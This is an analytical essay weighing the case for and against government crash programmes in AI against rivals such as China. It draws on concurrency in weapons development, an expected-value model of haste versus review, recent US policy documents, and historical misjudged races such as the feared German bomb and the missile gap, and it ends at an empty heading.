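# Speed versus deliberation in government AI development: the case for crash programmes and the case against

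## What a crash programme is

A crash programme is a project to which a government gives overriding priority, accepting higher cost and more technical risk to get the result sooner. Governments have mostly launched such programmes in wartime, or when they believed a rival was close to a strategic technology. The name comes from the submarine's crash dive, in which the crew cuts short normal procedures to get under water quickly. By 1940 Americans were using it to describe hurried radar production. Famous examples are the programmes that produced the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Since 2024 some American advisers have wanted the government to treat artificial intelligence this way, because they see China as a competitor for it. Critics reply that rushing a technology this poorly understood could do more harm than coming second.

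An early American example dates from 1917, when the US Navy needed a weapon against German submarines. Foote (1986), in *History of Concurrency*, an Air Force thesis on hurried weapons buying, recounts how an admiral told the engineer Elmer Sperry Jr. and a naval lieutenant to build some depth charges "in a hell of a hurry". When they asked what a depth charge looked like, he didn't know and told them to find out. Within four months Sperry had produced more than 500.

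Foote concludes from cases like this that a crash programme normally needs four things: a serious threat, wide latitude for its managers, unrestricted resources, and close cooperation between the government office and highly motivated contractors. He thinks the threat matters most because it is the reason anyone grants the other three. In practice, people only need to believe there is a threat, even if they are mistaken.

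### Neighbouring cases

Urgency looks like a better test of a crash programme than size. A crash programme keeps its deadline when it conflicts with the budget, the test plan or normal procedure, whereas an ordinary programme usually lets the date slip. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, consider size and urgency together. They estimate that the atomic bomb and the Moon landing each took about 0.4% of American GDP a year at their peak. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, averaged about $475 million a year during construction, and they put the ITER fusion reactor at just under $2 billion, but neither had comparable geopolitical urgency. They also cite the F-35 fighter, at a projected $16 billion a year, but a programme planned to last 60 years is not a crash programme. The depth charge was developed in a crash programme on a far smaller scale.

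Emergency use of a finished product is different again. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft. Of the 19 major models that the United States used in the war, only four were in production that June, according to Foote. Ordering more of those four meant buying a known product in a hurry. The other fifteen were not yet ready for production, and hurrying them meant hurrying the work that shows whether an aircraft is any good. (The line is blurrier than this makes it sound: engineers went on making significant changes to all 19 models throughout the war.)

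A crash programme needs only one government, unlike an arms race, which needs two sides, each building in response to the other. A state can run a crash programme against a rival that has barely started, so a government's haste is poor evidence of an arms race. In a race, the lead is the time by which one side is ahead of its nearest rival.

### Time, cost and technical risk

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) lists three ways to finish a development project sooner. Managers can put more people on it, with diminishing returns. They can start later steps before the earlier ones have yielded all their information. Or they can try several technical routes at once, because nobody knows which will work. This third method is called parallel development.

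Weapons buyers call the second method concurrency, which means starting production or construction before design and testing are finished. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, coined the word in 1958, and Foote regards it as a new name for what crash programmes had always done.

Suppose a new system needs two years of design, two of testing, and two to build the factory and produce the first units. In sequence, that takes six years. Starting construction alongside testing cuts it to four, but the builders then work from an untested design. If the tests expose a flaw at the end of the fourth year and the builders need a year to replace the faulty work, the system arrives after five years, still a year sooner than in sequence, but the government has paid for part of the factory twice. (This excludes time spent on the redesign itself, which the slower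 schedule would need too.) If the rework takes three years, the system arrives after seven, a year later than in sequence. On average, overlapping saves time if the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the years of rework, is less than the two years saved.

The P-47 fighter roughly followed this pattern. Its prototype flew in May 1941, ten months after design work began. Flight tests then led to design changes, and the Army kept the first several hundred aircraft out of combat. No squadron flew the P-47 in combat over Europe until 1943. Foote still considers this a gain because the Army had hundreds of P-47s ready three years after the first drawings.

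*Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, examined 14 American weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s. It measured concurrency as the share of initial operational testing (field trials under realistic conditions) remaining when the Pentagon approved production.

| Concurrency | Unit cost, as % of plan | Delay, as % of planned length |
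|---|---|---|
| High (4 programmes) | 288 | 49 |
| Medium (5 programmes) | 233 | 71 |
| Low (5 programmes) | 193 | 59 |

Programmes with more overlap tend to have more cost growth, but overlap accounts for only about 14% of the variation in cost growth and almost none of the variation in delay. The delay result is weaker than it looks, because Glass could compare each programme only with its own plan. A weapon finished in five years counts as late if the plan was four, while one finished in six counts as on time if the plan was six. The Pentagon had not drawn up slower alternative plans, so Glass could not measure how much time the overlap saved.

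The maturity of the technology probably matters more than the overlap itself, because an immature design is more likely to contain a flaw that forces rework. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, Congress's audit office, describes programmes that entered a rapid route meant to take five years with technologies that needed longer to develop, and delivery suffered as a result.

Parallel development also costs more because a team pays for attempts it turns out not to need. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, imagines ten candidate solutions, each with a one-in-five chance of working. A team that tries all ten at once has an 89% chance of success after one period and pays for ten attempts. A team that tries them one at a time may need ten periods to reach the same 89%, but it stops at the first success, so it pays for about four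 and a half attempts on average. As a team shortens the schedule by running more attempts at once, each further cut costs more than the one before.

At a meeting in the early 1960s, Schriever insisted that no such trade existed and that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He had some support from the economist Richard Nelson, who was then working out when parallel development was worth its cost. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) favoured it where the advance sought was large, the best route was uncertain, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. In a later example of his, which Scherer reworks, a fighter prototype costs $10 million and has a 40% chance of revealing a design that is quick and cheap to complete. Building two prototypes at once instead of one lowers an air force's expected spending from $90 million to $88 million and the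 expected time from 58 months to 50.8.

Scherer answers that the comparison omits a third option, building the next prototype only if the last one disappoints. Building up to three in turn lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but raises the expected time to 65.7 months, so faster development again costs more. Schriever's claim does hold for a needlessly slow project, since overheads mount every month, but speeding up a well-run project costs extra.

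Levin and Maas argue that money speeds up progress on a problem only after someone has broken it into parts that many people can work on at once. They doubt that the United States could have had an atomic bomb by 1935 even if it had devoted 40% of GDP to the effort in 1932.

### Review, deliberation and kinds of speed

A government in a hurry can also save time on checks. Glass lists fewer management reviews and fewer chances for budget changes among the advantages of a compressed schedule. "Review" in such discussions covers two distinct activities.

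Technical review is independent checking of whether a system works and is safe. In 1983 Congress created a Pentagon office for one part of this, operational testing. Its director advises the defense secretary and reports to Congress. Political deliberation is debate over whether to build or use a technology at all, among people with the authority to say no. Oversight, which overlaps with both, is the power of bodies outside a programme to inspect, question and stop it.

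The Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun illustrates the difference between testing and debate. Production began well before testing was complete. The tests then raised doubts about the gun's effectiveness, especially at long range, and in August 1985 the Pentagon cancelled it, having bought 146. The testers provided the evidence, but the decision lay with officials who had the power to stop the programme. Either activity can succeed while the other fails, since a weapon may pass every test and still be unwise to build, and a legislature may debate a gun at length and then buy an inaccurate one. An argument for shorter testing therefore doesn't by itself justify less debate, or vice versa.

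"Speed" can mean three things here. Speed in research is how soon a capability exists. Speed in fielding is how soon soldiers or officials have it. Speed of decision is how fast a system, or the person operating it, reacts in use. An air-defence gun that must fire within seconds may take ten years to develop. Crash programmes concern research and fielding. Whether machines should make battlefield decisions faster than people can follow is a separate question, and answering it does little to settle how quickly to build them.

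### The terms particular to AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, such as writing, planning, programming and scientific research. Levin and Maas use a stricter definition, which requires at least human-level performance in every cognitive domain. The definition matters in an argument about races because, under the looser one, AGI arrives earlier and two governments could disagree about whether one of them already has it.

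Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at those tasks. Levin and Maas give two reasons to expect it soon after AGI. A system with human-level understanding would keep computers' existing advantages in speed and memory. It might also improve its own design repeatedly, using each improved version to make the next. The second reason is a conjecture, but if progress did accelerate in that way, even a short lead might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

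Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Developers train a modern model on data and feedback rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and a model that does well in every test may still act differently in a situation no test covered. Alignment also does not guarantee good results, because a system perfectly aligned with a reckless user will pursue that user's reckless aims.

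Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It is worse than a malfunction. The crew of a faulty gun can stop firing it, and the factory in the example above can rebuild its production line. Overlapping work is a reasonable gamble when people can repair the mistakes, but nobody could repair a loss of control. The likelihood of such an outcome is disputed.

### Three forms of government AI programme

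The most ambitious form of crash programme is a state-led project to build the most advanced AI system. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress set up such a project for AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Levin and Maas point out that a government could instead spread the work over many sites or secretly support private companies.

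In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accept the case for a large national effort but reject the Manhattan Project as its model. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that a secret, centralised military project would lose public trust, concentrate power in a few hands, and feed a race in data centres and power plants, which China excels at building. They prefer an open, civilian programme, like the Apollo Moon programme, that would fund safety research, energy, public data, education and technical approaches that companies neglect. At Apollo's share of GDP, it would cost about $100 billion a year. Much of this is a crash programme only in scale, because work such as helping small businesses adopt AI has no completion date to bring forward.

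The second form is a national programme of AI for science, such as the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. The government combines its laboratories, data and supercomputers with AI to speed up research in many fields. Its aim is scientific results, and it can get them without owning the most capable model.

The third form, rapid military adoption of commercial models, also exists in the United States, where the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made it policy. Companies have already done the research, so the military is hurrying to field the models. This only partly resembles emergency use of a finished product, because companies finish their models for general customers. Military use involves classified data, an enemy trying to deceive the system, and far graver consequences when it errs. Much of the testing for those conditions is still to be done when the model arrives, and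 that testing is the work a tight deadline is most likely to cut short.

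## The argument from urgency and its five premises

The case for a crash programme in AI rests on the claim that competition with a rival justifies faster development with less review. Supporters of this argument from urgency rarely set it out in steps, but in its strongest form it has five premises and a conclusion.

1. A capable rival is racing. China has the researchers, industry and money to build very advanced AI, and it is trying to do so first.
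2. Being first matters greatly. The winner would gain a large and lasting advantage, perhaps a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A crash programme brings the date forward. With overriding priority and enough money, the United States would have the technology sooner than it otherwise would.
4. Review costs time that could decide the race. The lead may be a matter of months, and testing, certification and debate also take months.
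5. Coming second would be worse, in expectation, than the errors of haste. "In expectation" means after weighting each outcome by its probability, so a person can accept this premise and still admit that haste may end badly.

Therefore the government should run a crash programme and cut back review.

The first three premises support only the crash programme. The case for cutting back review also needs the last two, and someone could accept the first three but reject the fourth, for instance because much of the review can happen alongside the work. The conclusion also depends on there being no better way to keep a lead, such as export controls that slow the rival down or stronger protection against theft.

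Each premise needs its own evidence. Evidence on the first includes Chinese spending, chips and policy documents, and the American record of misjudging rivals, such as in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. For the second, one precedent is the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union tested four years after the United States, although a lead in AI might instead grow if AI systems speed up research on their successors. The histories of the bomb, missile and Moon programmes help with the third. Judging the fourth requires knowing how long reviews have taken and which faults they caught, and judging the fifth requires knowing whether people could undo the damage from a mistake.

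### A comparison in numbers

A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. Its numbers are illustrative, and it assumes that China does the same thing whether or not the United States hurries.

Suppose winning the race is worth 1, losing it 0, and a disaster minus k, where a disaster is an error so serious that it no longer matters who was ahead. Suppose also that a hurried programme has a 10% risk of disaster and, if it avoids one, a 70% chance of winning. For a careful programme, the figures are 4% and 50%.

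| | Disaster | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 10% | 63% | 27% | 0.63 − 0.10k |
| Care | 4% | 48% | 48% | 0.48 − 0.04k |

Hurrying raises the overall chance of winning by 15 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 6. It is worthwhile only if 0.15 is greater than 0.06k, so k, the drop from defeat to disaster divided by the drop from victory to defeat, must be below 2.5. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe will choose a small k and hurry, while someone who has human extinction in mind will choose a very large one.

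The careful programme's 0.5 depends on premise 1, that a capable rival is racing. Without such a rival, a careful programme would win whenever it avoided disaster, for an expected value of 0.96 − 0.04k. A hurried programme's expected value would be at most 0.90 − 0.10k, so care would be the better choice however mild the disaster.

The gap of 1 between winning and losing represents premise 2. Because k measures a disaster in units of that gap, halving the value of being first doubles k. A disaster with a k of 2 favours haste in the table, but if being first were worth half as much, the same disaster would have a k of 4 and favour care.

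Premises 3 and 4 together produce the rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and it matters how much each contributes. Suppose money and priority alone raise the chance to 0.6 without adding any risk, while cutting review adds the other 0.1 and all of the extra risk. A crash programme that keeps its reviews then has an expected value of 0.576 − 0.04k, and dropping the reviews pays only if k is below 0.9. At a k of 2, the careful programme is worth 0.40, the hurried one 0.43, and the crash programme with reviews 0.50. A government that compared only the first two would cut its reviews and miss the best option. (It is generous to assume that a crash programme adds no risk of its own, since overlapping design and production can add some even with every review in place.)

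Premise 5 is the claim that k is below the threshold, given the two disaster risks. Nobody can measure those risks well, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If the hurried programme's risk is 7% instead of 10%, the threshold rises to 5.7, and at 15% it falls to about 1. The threshold would also fall if China hurried in response, because that would reduce the gain from 0.5 to 0.7.

### Building AGI before a rival

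Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the fullest versions of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts or a joint venture with the leading companies. He expected superintelligence by 2030 and thought a lead of months might then decide a war.

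Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a forecast that the state will step in, whether or not that is a good thing. He cited the atomic bomb as a precedent. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expected AI to follow the same course, with officials slow to act until the evidence frightened them and then acting all at once.

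He also argued that the state should be in charge. In his view, elected governments have checks that have lasted for centuries, so they should command what may be the most powerful weapon in existence, rather than a company's chief executive or board. He thought companies couldn't keep Chinese spies from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the system. He also thought competing companies would struggle to slow down together for safety, and that regulation would be too slow for a period in which the situation might change every week.

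The possibility of theft weakens the third premise. If China can copy the weights as soon as they exist, a faster American programme also gives China the technology sooner, and the lead doesn't grow. Aschenbrenner recognised this, writing that without better security the United States might as well give up on its AGI effort. He wanted the government involved early partly to allow time for a crash programme in security.

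Aschenbrenner's point about safety changes the fourth premise. He wanted a clear lead partly so that the United States could "spend some of our lead" on safety problems when they became acute. This is a better argument than treating review as a luxury, because it makes time for review one purpose of having a lead. It works only if leaders know roughly how large their lead is and are willing to give some of it up. Aschenbrenner imagined a case in which tests of a system's alignment look ambiguous and its developers consider delaying the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He didn't say what they should do. If such reports can always override a delay, the country may never use its lead for safety.

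Much of this argument rests on assumptions. Aschenbrenner assumed that China would probably mount a formidable AGI effort, and he did not estimate how much sooner a state project would finish than the companies would. He was not sure that the government would manage the risks competently, but he was sure that leaving superintelligence to start-ups would be worse.

Five months later the argument reached Congress as official advice. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The Commission wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the project's suppliers to have a "DX rating", the higher of two priority ratings that oblige companies to fill defence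 orders ahead of others.

The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people at everything would meet the first standard but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. Officials racing to build AGI would need to know which standard they had to meet, because the second could take years longer.

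The Commission stated the second premise outright: whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power. It gave less support to the first. The key findings of *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that contains the recommendation, put the United States ahead in AI models and total computing power, and ahead with its partners in advanced chips. They describe the two countries as "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies as a whole, and none of them mentions AGI. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) includes requests for new assessments of Chinese military command systems and of America's ability to monitor Chinese stockpiles, but no request for an estimate of how close China is to AGI. (The commissioners also received classified briefings, so they may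 have known more than they published.)

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, defended it a few months later in an interview with Axios (2025). He said the country should assume "that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to discover it. That is sensible when responding to a false alarm costs little, but a crash programme costs a great deal. If ignorance of Chinese progress is reason enough to start one, it is also hard to see what evidence could count against doing so. One could apply the same caution to the AI itself and assume that its developers will be surprised by how hard it is to control.

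When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken acknowledged risks and said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. His answer addresses which government should have the technology, but loss of control means that neither government can correct it. The Commission did not propose cutting testing in its recommendation, but it did not provide for testing either, so the text supports at most the first three premises.

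The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes another way China could gain an advantage. Open models, which anyone can download, reduce the computing power needed to use AI in factories, and the factories then generate industrial data that competitors lack. China could benefit considerably from that strategy without racing to AGI, and an American AGI project would do little to counter it.

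### Fielding commercial models faster

The Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, applies the argument to a different race. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first", mainly by adopting models that American companies had already built. The strategy was one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation that day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

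In the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He told the department's chief AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to give a first demonstration. One was to provide commercial models to the department's three million staff, and another was to develop AI agents for battle management, up to and including "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it.

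Hegseth listed testing, certification and security approvals among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and told officials to judge risks "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and much testing is required only by the department's own rules. These measures put the fourth premise into practice. Hegseth did not say how much time the existing reviews take, or which of them had delayed a useful system without making it safer.

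He stated the fifth premise in one sentence, saying officials must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He did not estimate either risk or define "alignment". Since the subject is AI, the word is most naturally read in its technical sense. But the sentence comes in a paragraph about adoption rates and learning speed, so he may have meant agreement among the department's many offices, in which case the premise is an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy.

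If he meant the technical sense, the sentence is too broad. A misaligned writing assistant might produce a bad memo, while a misaligned agent that helps choose targets might get people killed. The two have very different values of k, so a department could reasonably hurry the first and test the second for as long as necessary.

Hegseth also had an argument for speed that did not depend on the race. He wanted the department to put AI in operators' hands, collect their feedback within days and update the systems continuously, so that failures would speed up learning. Use exposes faults that laboratory tests miss, and early fielding may be the best test available for software that people can correct quickly. Early fielding suits errors that are easy to see and do little harm, but a fault that appears only when an enemy tries to deceive the system may stay hidden through months of routine use.

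The public text names no rival, and Hegseth wrote that the United States already leads in military use of AI, so the first premise appears there only as a general reference to adversaries. The second premise also needs a different defence here. The first builder of superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it is much less obvious that the first army to install a model any customer can buy would gain one. The advantage would have to come from learning to use such models well. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the board, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth ordered the AI office to measure deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but he did not ask for a separate count of accidents or failures, which officials would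 need to check whether moving quickly was working.

### Pauses and guardrails

By September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea because he sees AI leadership as a contest with China, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, explained the reasoning in a television interview on 30 September, days before Trump named him to chair a new Super Intelligence Force. He called superintelligence a national security issue and said it would be unsound for the United States to back away while other countries developed it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

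Clayton's point is a good objection to one country pausing alone. It is weaker against a coordinated slowdown, in which China would also stop, though he could reply that nobody has shown it would agree or keep its word. His point also doesn't show that review should be lighter, since a government can refuse to pause and still test everything it builds. Clayton compared AI with aviation, where he said the country promoted the industry and safety at the same time. If that comparison is right, the fourth premise is wrong, or at least exaggerated.

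He also argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI. Liability can make companies more careful, but courts mostly apply it after someone has been hurt, so relying on it assumes that someone will still be able to sue after the damage. Clayton's remarks later in October were similarly general. In an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, he said the United States needed to stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and had "to lead and lead responsibly". He grouped the four countries together as competitors, although an argument about a lead of months depends on how close the nearest of them is.

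That autumn, the administration was still relying on private companies and voluntary safeguards, so the state takeover that Aschenbrenner predicted had not happened. The dates he gave for it had not yet passed.

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* (2026) describes a closed debate in which two teams of Harvard students argued over the same choice. They debated whether the current strategy, defined by two executive orders, the White House's AI Action Plan and Hegseth's memorandum, was sufficient to safeguard national security. Because the students took assigned sides, the debate is better evidence of how people frame the issue than of what they believe.

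The team defending the strategy said that the worst danger was falling behind technologically and that moving first was the best deterrent. It argued that a decisive strategic advantage might matter so much that the country couldn't wait for proper legislation, and that an imperfect strategy today was better than a perfect one tomorrow. The last claim makes the choice look easier than it is, because hardly anyone proposes waiting for perfection, and the practical choice is usually whether to spend another month on a particular test.

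The opposing team replied that winning a race is not a strategy, because new capabilities make a country safer only if it also has the authorities, supply chains and rules to use them well, and those might not keep up with the models. The students also doubted that energy and computing power would grow fast enough to sustain the pace, and warned that wider access to expert knowledge would make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier. Both teams agreed that faster development was crucial, but disagreed about whether it would make the country safer or lead to escalation, and about how much risk the government should accept to achieve it.

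## Is the rival racing?

The argument from urgency begins with the premise that a capable rival is racing. The rival may have a crash programme aimed at the same goal. But it may also have the people, industry and money for one and be using them for something else. Or it may be content to go slowly until it sees the other side hurry, in which case a government that hurries because it fears a race will start one.

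Governments rarely know whether a rival is racing, so they have to act on a probability. The numerical example above gives a rough idea of how high that probability must be to justify hurrying. Against a racing rival, hurrying gained 0.15 − 0.06k, where k measures how bad a disaster is. Against a rival that wasn't racing, hurrying lost at least 0.06 + 0.06k. If p is the probability that the rival is racing, hurrying is better only when k is below 3.5p − 1. If the rival is certain to be racing, the threshold is 2.5, as before, but at even odds it drops to 0.75. If p is below about 29%, care is better however mild the disaster.

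### The feared German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the leading physicists. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had seen no intelligence on German work and assumed that the Germans were as capable as his own team and might have started earlier. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the American programme.

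That same month, Germany was deciding not to try to build a bomb. In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union going badly, the authorities had ordered an end to research that wouldn't produce results in time to use in the war, and the army soon handed its uranium project to a civilian council. In June 1942 Heisenberg told a military delegation that he doubted a bomb was feasible, and Germany gave up the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, funded the V-2 rocket instead. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, put the cost of the V-2 at two billion marks and the budget of the whole wartime nuclear programme at about ten million.

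Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Mark Walker considers the American and German projects comparable until the summer of 1942 and says Speer kept supporting the research after that. Popp and colleagues think Germany never had a bomb project to abandon. An army report of February 1942 praised plutonium as an explosive, but its technical chapters recorded no work on it, and nobody in the project had worked out how a bomb would function. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun in about mid-1940, though even then the odds were poor. Both accounts agree that the German state never attempted the huge industrial effort a bomb required, so the dispute has limited bearing on whether Germany was racing.

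The Allies realised only slowly that they were not in a race with Germany for the atomic bomb. Arjun Makhijani recounts that an American committee reported in August 1943 that Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war went on too long. By the end of that year British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this conclusion as final while it left some reports unexplained. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a group of congressmen in February that the United States was probably in a race. By June he was speaking of the race in the past tense.

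The best evidence came from Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize laboratories, documents and physicists. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have had doubts until the following spring, when the Allies had captured the German materials and scientists.

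Work on the American bomb continued regardless. In *Rotblat Account*, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it was clear that the Germans had given up on their own bomb, Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist there to leave for that reason, and security officials forbade him to discuss it with his colleagues.

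Rotblat later collected the reasons the others had for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms about the work. Popp and colleagues add that by 1944 the project had become so large and costly that stopping was out of the question. Fear of a German bomb had started the programme, but by then people had other reasons to continue it, so better intelligence would probably have changed little.

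### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and it launched two satellites within the next few months. American intelligence agencies judged that the missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be on a "crash" basis, according to a CIA (1975) history of their estimates. If the Soviet Union built several hundred ICBMs before the United States had a comparable force, it might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

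Soviet missiles were hard to count because nobody could find them. A group of intelligence officers reported in April 1960 that the only operational launch site was the test range at Tyuratam. That August the intelligence agencies agreed on a new estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, which the US State Department later published. They admitted that they couldn't positively identify any operational site apart from the test facilities, and they relied partly on indirect evidence, such as what they knew of Soviet strategy and production methods and what Soviet planners might hope to achieve with a given number of missiles. That left plenty of room for disagreement, and the projections in the table differ by a factor of three or four. The figures for mid-1961 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

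| Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force projection, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA projection, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy projection, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Later estimate | 10–25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles and bombers built in response, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force. The Army objected to both the numbers and the method. Its intelligence chief argued that the failure to find missile sites was itself important evidence, and that his colleagues were overestimating the Soviet force because they had set that evidence aside as insufficient.

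Reconnaissance satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half the Soviet territory where ICBM sites were most likely. The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still argued for about 50. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who had believed in the missile gap, later put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about 40 American ones.

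The September estimate also offers an explanation. It judges that in about 1958 Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to press ahead with a smaller successor. By September they were testing the successor while building its launch sites, an example of concurrency. The Soviet Union was therefore hurrying, but to deploy a later missile than the one the Americans feared. By October 1963 it had 105 to 120 operational launchers, according to a later estimate published by the US State Department. The build-up came later and was smaller than even the Army and Navy had predicted.

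### The Moon and the Soviet bomb

On 25 May 1961, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out. The Soviet Union was plainly competing in space, but it had made no such commitment. Its leaders approved a landing only in August 1964, in response to the American programme. Their giant N1 rocket then failed on all four flights between 1969 and 1972.

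Kennedy's advisers had chosen the Moon partly because the Soviet Union had no head start there. Wernher von Braun, the leading American rocket engineer, wrote in April 1961 that a landing required a rocket with roughly ten times the performance of existing Soviet ones, which the Soviets were unlikely to have. Drawing a rival into the race did little damage in this case, but it could do far more with AI. In the numerical example, a careful programme facing an idle rival wins 96% of the time, while a hurried one that provokes the rival into racing may win as little as 63% of the time and has a higher risk of disaster.

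The Americans made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union, which was closer to an atomic bomb than they thought. It had run a small atomic project since 1943, and Stalin turned it into a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima. In July 1949 American analysts thought the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets, helped by espionage, tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. They were racing in large part because of what they had seen the United States do, and the United States had begun its own programme for fear of Germany, which wasn't racing.

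### Belfield's argument and a reply

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, argues that fears of a German bomb and a missile gap were the same mistake. Both times, intelligent, well-meaning people became convinced that they were racing a totalitarian enemy for survival, when the enemy had decided not to race. He thinks the main effect was to bring dangerous weapons forward, the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and the ICBM build-up by about five years. He worries that AI researchers will one day perceive an "AGI gap" and call for their own sprint.

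Belfield draws three lessons. People should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they start sprinting themselves. They should be wary of secrecy, which in both cases helped the mistaken belief survive and kept doubters out of decisions. And experts should remember how much power they have, because a sprint can't succeed without them.

One reply is that the people who made these decisions acted reasonably on what they knew. This is a strong defence of the choice made in 1942. According to Walker, the two projects were then at a similar stage, and a Nazi monopoly on the atomic bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified a large effort. Belfield himself concedes that the scientists were arguably right to join, given the information they had. But the defence is weaker for the decision to carry on, because the programme continued unchanged even though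 the evidence had changed a great deal by the end of 1944.

The missile gap is harder to excuse. The Army and Navy had much the same evidence as the Air Force and came much closer to the truth, although their projection for mid-1961 was still at least double the later estimate. Cautious officials could reasonably have planned for more missiles than they could see, but they had less reason to treat one of the higher projections as fact.

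Belfield's history has weaknesses too. President Eisenhower gave the American ICBM programme top national priority in 1955, two years before the first Soviet test, so the missile gap may have enlarged that programme but didn't start it. Nobody can know how long the atomic bomb would have taken without the wartime project, so "a decade" is only a plausible guess. The Soviet Union did eventually build a large missile force, so the Americans were mainly wrong about its size and timing. This lesson is narrower than Belfield's, but it applies directly to an argument that rests on a lead of a few months.

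### China and AI

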